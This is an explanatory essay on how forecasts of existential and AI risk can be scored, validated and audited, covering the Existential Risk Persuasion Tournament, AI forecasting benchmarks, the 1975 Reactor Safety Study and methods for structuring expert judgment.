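Organisers can follow experts' forecasts for years instead of testing the experts on ten seed questions. In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for near and distant events, and the organisers score the near-term forecasts as they learn the outcomes. They can then check whether the people who did well give higher or lower long-range estimates than everyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022.

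### The 2022 tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate among 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and disease. The tournament rewarded accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's predictions more accurate. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so most of the money rewarded other things. According to Scott Alexander's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), participants could earn it by persuading others, predicting lesser events such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, or guessing what other participants would say.

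Alexander notes that Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over several decades. Neither would clearly have met the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, which was more than 10% of people dying within five years. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so a forecast of extinction could come true with a few thousand people still alive.

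| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The figures for AI come from Alexander's post, and those for nuclear war from a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The institute says the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. As ratios, the two gaps in the extinction estimates are almost the same, about eight for AI and seven for nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others, so their answers on AI may partly reflect a general view of how fragile civilisation is, and not only what they knew about AI.

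Months of argument did little to reduce the disagreement between the groups. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, recalled that he had met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers asked participants to debate many questions, but he would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many other superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

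Disagreement about the speed of progress explains only part of the gap. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work) would exist by 2070, their median for extinction by AI rose from 0.38% to just 1%. The groups also gave similar forecasts of how well AI would do on three standard tests in 2030. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants again, and most kept their estimates. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project that the institute ran with sceptics and worried participants to find out why they disagreed.

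Other forecasters with good records gave much higher numbers. In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a similar global catastrophe at 30%, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, whose 13 members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. These questions were worded differently from the tournament's, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A government that wanted to follow the best forecasters would therefore have to choose between conflicting estimates.

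### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results, which showed that both groups had underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
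| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives this set of results a probability about 65 times higher under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence in the experts' favour if the results were independent, but they all resulted from rapid improvement in language models. If they are treated as one result, the experts' advantage is a factor of about three.

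Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. A general tendency to expect rapid technological change would produce the same pattern, so their better results on AI don't prove that they understood it better.

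Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked near the third percentile of participants.

Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median did better than predicting no change, but no evidence that it did better than extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

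The success of these rules is a reason to be cautious about relying on track records to judge forecasts of extinction. A rule that always predicts no change gives extinction a probability of zero, yet it would have an excellent record in every year that people were alive to check it, including the last year before a catastrophe.

### What the missing correlation can establish

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In this sample, more accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than less accurate ones.

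The result makes a strong relationship between skill and opinion unlikely among these participants, but a modest one is still possible. Even if all 169 had answered every question, the margin of error for a correlation near zero would have been about 0.15 in either direction. The accuracy scores are also noisy because they come from only 38 questions, several of which were related. If luck accounted for half the variation in the scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and opinion would appear as only about 0.2. The organisers had also recruited people who were likely to forecast well, and the effect of skill is hard to detect in a group whose members are similarly skilled.

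A larger sample would reduce these problems, but the main one would remain: the institute could compare near-term accuracy only with opinions about extinction, because nobody has measured accuracy about extinction. Even if the best forecasters had all given low estimates, those estimates would deserve more weight only if skill at predicting next year's hydrogen price carried over to forecasts about the end of the century. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether skilled short-range forecasters also do well over long ranges. The lack of correlation therefore gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 1% or the experts' 6%, and it doesn't show that the two estimates are equally good.

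More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he affirms it, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he does not. Either result will be some evidence of which group better predicted the arrival of AGI, but the superforecasters' answers on the assumption that AGI exists suggest that their main disagreement with the experts is about what would happen next.

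### Why waiting does not settle small probabilities

It might seem that the forecasters who give high estimates will eventually be shown wrong if nothing happens. The difficulty is how long this takes. Suppose that one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. A year without extinction has a probability of 0.999 on the first view and 0.99 on the second, so each quiet year multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The number of quiet years needed to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1 is

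*n* = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331.

Reaching odds of only 3 to 1 would take about 121 years. These periods apply when the forecasters disagree by a factor of ten and the judge starts with no preference between them.

Extinction would also probably end the test early if the more worried forecaster were right. At a risk of 1% a year, humanity has only a 3.6% chance of surviving for 331 years, compared with 72% at a risk of 0.1% a year. The ratio of these two probabilities is the 20 to 1 that the judge was waiting for.

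Waiting until 2100 would barely help show which of the tournament's two groups was right. If AI has not caused extinction by then, a judge who initially thought the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% equally likely to be right should raise the chance that the superforecasters were right from 50% to only 50.7%.

The calculation also assumes that the annual risk is constant. If a forecaster expects almost all the danger to come from a technology that does not yet exist, humanity's survival until its invention is very little evidence against the forecast. Researchers who want an answer sooner have to measure something other than extinction, and there are two main proposals.

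### Predicting another group's answer

In reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly divide forecasters with strong records into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends pairing every question that will take years to resolve with a question of this kind. A team might estimate the probability of an engineered pandemic within 25 years and then predict the other team's estimate. The organisers can score the second answer within days. They can also use the method for questions that no event will settle, such as which policies would reduce a risk most.

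The method rests on the assumption that if two teams rewarded for predicting each other's conclusions have similar skills and evidence but can't communicate, each should predict best by working out the true answer. Everyone would then do best by thinking hard and reporting honestly, as they would under the Brier score.

But other strategies can also score well. Suppose every member of both teams privately believes the risk is 5%, but expects the other team to say 1% because that sounds more respectable. Each team predicts that the other will say 1%, and gives 1% as its own answer to match. Both predictions are exactly right, and neither team can improve its score by changing its prediction on its own. Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, who proposed the method, recognise this problem and try to set ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing unattractive.

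Even honest, hard-working teams can share a mistake. Someone who had correctly predicted the superforecasters' exact answer on the mathematics olympiad in 2022 would have said 2.3% and received a perfect reciprocal score. As a forecast of the event itself, 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Karger and his colleagues say that reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy were highly correlated in earlier research, at least in the short run. They call the method a "silver standard" and want researchers to trust it only where it proves useful. Nobody can check whether that correlation holds for forecasts of extinction.

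In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This could mean that people with good judgment see less danger. It could also arise without any difference in judgment, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. A participant who privately believed extinction was 40% likely would probably overestimate everyone else's answers, while one who believed it was 1% likely would come close just by assuming that others agreed. To separate the explanations, researchers could check whether participants with high estimates also predicted others badly on questions where their own views were typical.

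### Forecasting smaller harms

The other substitute is to forecast harms that people would survive. Harford sees an advantage in asking about losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, because we can observe them and might learn something from them about larger risks. Such forecasts can also resolve faster. If one forecaster puts the chance of such an event at 3% a year and another at 30%, ten years without one would favour the first by more than 20 to 1. A single event in the first year would favour the second by 10 to 1.

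This approach assumes that small and large harms have enough in common that success in forecasting one makes estimates of the other more credible. The assumption is reasonable for asteroid impacts, because asteroids of different sizes obey the same physics. It is much less secure if the large harm requires steps that never occur in the small one, a weakness that also limits seed questions about AI-assisted fraud.

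Choosing the right questions can help. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers should be informative about AI risk. Experts who say in advance which near-term events would change their minds will find it harder to explain those events away later. But the questions reflect what these experts consider relevant, and the experts could be wrong.

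The harm must also be common enough for the record to distinguish between forecasts. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports a survey of 46 specialists and 22 expert forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams at solving virology laboratory problems. Such an epidemic would be far smaller than extinction, yet it would take almost 250 years without one for the evidence to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1.

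### The expert panel's ninth wave

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included questions about both small and large harms. The experts' median answers show how much an estimate depends on the threshold of harm and the condition in the question.

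| AI-caused event | Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | None | not given | 62% | not given |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Slow AI progress by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Superforecasters put the chance of the smaller event at 70%, and the public at 35%. The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about moderate harm from AI, although in 2022 they had been much less worried than the experts about extinction. The two panels had different members, but the contrast is still a reason not to treat concern about AI as a single opinion that people hold more or less strongly.

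The smaller event could provide an early test of the panel's forecasts. The experts estimated that, if it happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031 and an even chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying these by the 62% chance that it happens by 2050 gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These figures are approximate because a product of medians need not be the median of the products.

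If the smaller event happens, it will provide little evidence about the larger one. A disaster that kills 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, would be about 16 million times as deadly as one that kills 50. If death tolls follow a power law with an exponent between 0.4 and 1, as in the earlier example of 20 disasters, between one in 760 and one in 16 million of the events that kill at least 50 people would kill at least 800 million. The causes may also differ. Respondents most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A power grid failure caused by faulty software would provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

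Experts also forecast the financial losses that Americans report from cyber-enabled crime, a figure the FBI already publishes. These losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Researchers will be able to score a forecast against the published figure only if its scenario comes true, so they can't score either one if AI progress falls between the two.

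The chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, but slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths. If AI advances quickly, rival countries might also be racing each other and neglecting safety. The race would then account for some of the extra risk, and might continue even if something else slowed progress. The institute says only that the comparison partially identifies the additional risk from rapid progress. To learn what a policy would do, it would have to ask about that policy and hold other conditions fixed.

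### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, explains that the questions concern events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so the systems can't have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the institute generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

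In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, so the institute claims only that the systems have "likely" reached parity.

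The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The institute last collected superforecasts for the benchmark in 2024 and has used a statistical adjustment to compare them with later AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with human performance from a fixed point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

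Dominus (2026) also objects, in *The copier line*, that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price with each question from a prediction market, and that this price is already a good forecast. Of 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. Their similar scores on these questions might therefore mean that both had learned when to leave the price unchanged, and questions about extinction have no comparable price to start from.

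*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored AI systems in each of four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the differences was not statistically significant. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The blog Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests, but says that AI forecasters are now close to skilled humans. Even if they have not fully caught up, there is no longer much reason to dismiss an ordinary short-range forecast just because a machine produced it.

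### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard that publishes AI models' forecasts of catastrophes. At its launch on 11 September 2026, it used GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The models' probabilities at launch were higher than the human experts' median forecasts from a few months earlier.

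| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | AIRO | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Harford puts the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at less than 5%, while the launch post gave 6%. The dashboard's weekly updates may explain the difference, so citations of it should include the date. The models' forecasts are also not fully independent of the experts' forecasts, because models that search the web can find the panel's published answers.

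The dashboard includes smaller harms, such as cyber incidents and human-caused epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute counts deaths, illness and economic damage towards the same thresholds, and treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion of damage, or $2.2 million per death. A forecast of "100,000 deaths or equivalent" can therefore come true without anyone dying. The institute also asks how the risk depends on AI progress over the next six months, measured by an index of AI capabilities. If progress is at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%.

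The institute cites the July parity result as a reason to take these forecasts seriously. But Cassi's system led that comparison, and it combines models with its own forecasting procedure, while AIRO uses a different set-up. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. That gap is small and may soon close. The larger problem is that even a system that had clearly beaten every superforecaster would have done so on questions unlike those about extinction.

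ForecastBench's questions resolve quickly. Good Judgment complains in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the resolved ones are skewed towards the shortest periods, and no AI system has been forecasting long enough to have a record over decades. Many of the questions, unlike extinction, also have a long series of past values to work from. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The systems have probably improved since then, but the factor of 1.42 depends on their ability to answer conditional questions.

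AI progress has been unusually hard to predict. Alexander says that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating it. As an example, he cites the 5% chance they gave that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 2026. Some of the experts he consulted don't think forecasters are especially weak on AI. Developments in AI are linked, so forecasters may have made one large mistake that shows up in many questions. If so, the mistake might not recur, but a tendency to rely too much on past rates of change would also affect estimates of AI risk. Telling a model to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't solve this. The institute's researchers told Alexander that the models then raise all their AI-related estimates without working out what would follow.

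AIRO's models put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01%, but nobody knows whether they can distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% risk. Researchers could test this by asking them about thousands of rare but ordinary events, such as whether a particular factory will burn down next month, which would be too many questions for a human panel. If events that a model rated at 0.01% happened 0.1% of the time, about 3,000 independent questions would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. There would be no reason to trust a model's 0.01% estimates for any kind of risk if it failed this test. Passing would show that it can estimate small probabilities when it has information about similar events.

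For long-range forecasts, Alexander describes an ideal experiment in which researchers remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and ask it to predict what came next. Developers already run versions of this over short periods, though *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcomes often leaks in. A version without leaks could show whether a system with no knowledge of events after 1950 would have foreseen the growth of nuclear arsenals or the spread of computers, and whether its 10% forecasts over decades came true 10% of the time. It could not test forecasts of extinction in this way, because humanity survived every period that researchers can use, so the system that gave extinction the lowest probability would always score best.

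## What an outsider needs in order to audit an estimate

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but an outsider can check how its author arrived at it. To audit an estimate, the outsider traces each number to a measurement, a document or a person, then repeats the calculation from those inputs to see whether it gives the same result. Validation is a separate check that compares the method's past probabilities with what happened.

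An estimate can pass an audit and still be badly wrong. Suppose an engineer is estimating how often both cooling pumps in a plant will fail to start. Each pump fails once in 100 bench tests, so the engineer multiplies the two rates and reports one in 10,000. An auditor finds the test records, repeats the multiplication and gets the same answer. But in the plant both pumps draw water from the same tank, which is empty one day in 1,000. The true probability is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the estimate. Testing the pumps together in the plant would expose the mistake, because 10,000 attempts would produce about 11 joint failures instead of one.

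An auditor who knew the plant might have asked about the tank, so it helps if auditors understand the subject as well as the arithmetic. There is no equivalent of the 10,000 attempts for extinction. Rae and Alexander warn that expert panels and formal techniques make people more confident in a safety analysis, whether or not they make it more accurate. A complete set of records could have the same effect.

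### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, a three-year project directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. No commercial reactor had melted its core, so Rasmussen's team calculated the probability with fault trees and with event trees, which follow an initial failure forward to its possible consequences. They estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of operating a reactor. According to the NRC (1979), its press release had put the annual chance that a person living near a nuclear plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion.

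Some officials had been nervous from the start. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, of the NRC's predecessor, asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" After a congressman complained about the published study, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study's basic method sound. They couldn't tell whether its probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain it had greatly understated its uncertainty. In a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when the host asked whether this meant that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

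The operating record was too short to test the study's estimate. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. By the 3/*n* rule, which also shows Fouchier's mistake about laboratory infections, this record is compatible with any rate up to about 1% per reactor-year, 200 times the study's estimate.

The study was also hard to audit. It was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and Lewis and colleagues described going from the main report to one appendix after another without finding the final explanation of a calculation. About 30 pages of one appendix repeated the main report word for word. Another appendix cited both passages without saying they were identical, so a reader could have mistaken one source for two.

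Where the reviewers could repeat a calculation, they sometimes got a different answer. The study concluded that if an accident contaminated groundwater flowing into a river, the radioactive strontium in the river would stay well below the legal limit. But its own figures implied a release of more than 100 curies a day into a river carrying 13,000 cubic feet of water per second, or about 32 billion litres a day. Each litre would then contain roughly three billionths of a curie, ten times the limit at the time.

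Redoing the calculations would not have revealed some other mistakes. Suppose two safety systems each fail once in 1,000 times. Both fail once in a million times if the failures are independent, and once in 1,000 times if they always occur together. To allow for shared causes, Rasmussen's team multiplied these two limits and took the square root, which here gives about one in 32,000. Anyone can reproduce that number, but there is no physical reason for it to be the true probability. Lewis and colleagues called the method incorrect. The team had used it to conclude that earthquakes contributed little to the risk, although an earthquake shakes every system in the plant at once.

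A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already shown that a shared cause can affect several safety systems at once. The accident was more serious because builders had broken the rules for keeping the cables of different systems apart. Lewis and colleagues noted that a reader of the study would not have learned that fire was an important way for an accident to begin.

The study offered some validation, with observed failure rates within a factor of four of the fault-tree predictions in 50 comparisons. But the reviewers pointed out that these comparisons covered simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rates depended on a single component with a known record. The comparisons did little to test the difficult part, working out how a whole reactor fails.

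In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still let its staff use the method to compare designs and rank possible accidents, where they had enough data. It also told them to send the review to everyone known to have received the study, to stop distributing the study without it, and to find out which past decisions had relied on the numbers. People who revise an estimate of existential risk rarely try to reach everyone still using the old one.

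Some specialists thought Lewis's group had been too pessimistic about what anyone could know. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error range too small by a factor of 13. Its analysts agreed with Lewis's group that the range was too narrow, but believed they could tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

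Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year implies only a 2.5% chance of a core melt in 500 reactor-years, but a single accident can't establish the true rate, and whether a partial melt counts is debatable. The study's ranking of causes was a better guide to the accident. It had identified operating disturbances, small coolant leaks and human error as important, and all three played a part at Three Mile Island. Lewis and colleagues had complained before the accident that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this ranking.

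### Peer review from the beginning

In April 1989 the NRC published a draft of NUREG-1150, its successor to the Reactor Safety Study. The draft assessed five American plants. Its analysts used formal panels of experts for questions that measurements could not settle, and recorded the experts' reasons along with their probabilities. This time the NRC requested a peer review of the draft, because it expected the results to influence its policy on severe accidents.

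Experts can disagree even when their work is well documented. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazards at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States relied on experts and reached significantly different results. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the power industry's research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts. Its guidelines appeared in 1997, and engineers in several countries have followed them.

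NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes the current procedure. A technical team collects the relevant data and models, including models its members dislike. It then builds a weighted set of models to represent the best estimate, the spread around it and the outer limits that the evidence can support. There are four levels of study:

| Level | How the study works |
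|---|---|
| 1 | A small team reviews the literature and builds the models, with at least two peer reviewers |
| 2 | The team also consults outside experts and studies preliminary results before finishing the models |
| 3 | A larger team holds three workshops, where advocates of rival models defend them, with ideally five reviewers |
| 4 | Several experts or teams build separate models, and a facilitator integrates them |

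At every level, the reviewers start work while the study is still under way, because a serious objection raised at the end might mean repeating almost all of it. The team must document its work well enough for an outsider to reproduce the calculations, and the reviewers must send the sponsor a closing letter.

The NRC acknowledges in its guidelines that there is "no quantitative test" to prove that a team has captured the right range of interpretations, so confidence has to come from the procedure and the reviewers' endorsement. This is a reasonable substitute for validation when nobody can check the answer, but it is weaker, especially if the reviewers and the team learned the subject from the same people and share the same blind spots.

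One SSHAC practice would suit panels on extinction. During early calculations, analysts can divide the results by a reference value, so that the experts see which assumptions matter most without seeing the overall hazard. This makes the experts less likely to adjust their models towards a figure they expected. The organisers of an AI panel could likewise show that changing one step doubles the final probability, without revealing whether it doubles from 1% or from 10%.

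SSHAC teams also leave out models they consider indefensible, instead of giving them tiny weights to look inclusive. The choice has large effects when probabilities are small. Suppose all but one of a team's models give a risk of 0.1%, and the other gives 50%. Leaving out the extreme model gives 0.1%, while giving it a weight of just 1% raises the result to about 0.6%. An auditor therefore needs to know which models the team rejected and why, as well as which ones it used. The NRC has since adapted the procedure to floods, but nobody seems to have used it for a hazard with no physical record.

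### Rules for documenting expert judgment

SSHAC relies on reviewers to judge whether a team has represented the evidence fairly. Roger Cooke, whose classical model weights experts by their answers to seed questions, wanted to test the experts themselves. In his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, he set out four principles:

- **Scrutability:** reviewers can see the data, the experts' names and answers, and the calculations, and can reproduce the results.
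- **Empirical control:** analysts test the experts' answers against facts.
- **Neutrality:** the method encourages experts to state what they really believe.
- **Fairness:** analysts don't judge the experts before seeing how they perform.

Scrutability can conflict with neutrality, because an expert who knows that an employer will read a signed estimate has a reason to adjust it to suit the employer. Panels on extinction can't fully satisfy empirical control, but they can state what they haven't tested.

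Hanea and colleagues argue that expert judgments need the same empirical control and transparency as any other data, and they call informal, unstructured methods "simply unscientific". They expect a structured procedure to consult more than one expert, avoid unstructured group discussion and ask questions whose answers someone could in principle verify. These requirements would exclude most personal estimates of AI risk in newspapers, which seems too harsh if it means ignoring those estimates altogether.

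The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance on expert knowledge elicitation turns such principles into tasks. A working group frames the problem, a steering group chooses the experts and the protocol, and an elicitation group runs the sessions. Dividing the work makes it harder for one person to choose the question, the panel and the method to suit a conclusion. Afterwards, the organisers need to report the results for users such as risk managers, who may read nothing else. They also need to produce a fuller technical record, which a critic needs in order to check the question, the evidence, the choice of experts, the procedure and how the organisers combined the answers.

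### Words that stand for numbers

Even a well-documented estimate can mislead people if its authors summarise it in words rather than numbers. In 1951 American intelligence officers reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped produce the report, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

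Some organisations now define their terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, use different sets of terms.

| Term | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
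| Lowest term on the scale | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("almost no chance" or "remote") |

An American intelligence analyst would call an event with a 40% probability "unlikely", while an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". Neither scale suits existential risks. The analyst's scale, Directive 203, has no term for probabilities below 1%, so it can't express the 0.38% chance of extinction by AI that superforecasters estimated in 2022. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers both that estimate and the one-in-100,000 chance per century of an extinction-level asteroid impact, which is 380 times smaller.

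Definitions also fail if readers don't use them. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues asked Americans to interpret sentences from IPCC reports containing terms such as "very unlikely", and they later repeated the work in 24 countries. Readers tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term reduced the gap. For an extinction estimate, the simplest remedy is to put the number in the sentence, since a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 30% misunderstands the risk far more seriously than one who mistakes 1% for 2%.

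The IPCC also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of the outcome. Confidence, from very low to very high, describes how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Someone tossing an ordinary coin can give heads a 50% chance with very high confidence. Someone who knows that a coin is bent, but not which way, may also say 50%, but with much less confidence that the coin would land heads half the time. Two estimates of a 1% chance of extinction differ in the same way if one is based on a long geological record and the other on six people's intuition. Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might take "high confidence" to mean that the event is probable.

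### A checklist for auditors

The following records would let an outsider trace and reproduce most estimates based on expert judgment.

| What to ask for | Error that its absence can hide |
|---|---|
| The exact question, with its threshold, date and conditions | Experts answered different questions, or someone later broadened the claim |
| How the organisers chose experts, and how many people declined or dropped out | A self-selected group appears to speak for a profession |
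| The interests of the experts, organisers and sponsors | People with something to gain pushed the answer in one direction |
| The evidence file, with dates | Everyone relied on the same outdated or one-sided source |
| Each expert's answers before and after discussion | The average conceals two camps, or people gave in to pressure |
| Each expert's reasons | Someone misread the question or counted a safeguard twice |
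| The rule for combining answers, and when the organisers fixed it | They chose the rule after seeing which result it gave |
| Results of any tests of the experts or the method | Readers assume an accuracy that nobody has measured |
| A sensitivity analysis | One guess determines the result |
| Dissenting opinions and unresolved objections | Apparent agreement conceals a serious dispute |
| Earlier versions, with dates and reasons for changes | People continue to cite a number that its author has abandoned |

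A missing record doesn't prove that the corresponding error occurred, and the number of records available doesn't measure an estimate's accuracy. Some gaps matter much more than others. Without the exact question, nobody knows what the number refers to, even if every other record is available. For example, charts in the Reactor Safety Study's summary were labelled "fatalities" but showed only early deaths, not later deaths from cancer. Reviewers of the draft repeatedly asked the team to correct the label, but it didn't.

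Auditors rarely have time to trace everything, so they should start with a sensitivity analysis. Suppose an analyst multiplies three steps with best estimates of 85%, 20% and 3%, which gives 0.51%. The auditor then sets one step at a time to its lowest and highest plausible values.

| Step | Plausible range | Resulting probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous technology becomes available | 80–90% | 0.48–0.54% |
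| Someone misuses it | 10–40% | 0.26–1.0% |
| Defences fail completely | 1–10% | 0.17–1.7% |

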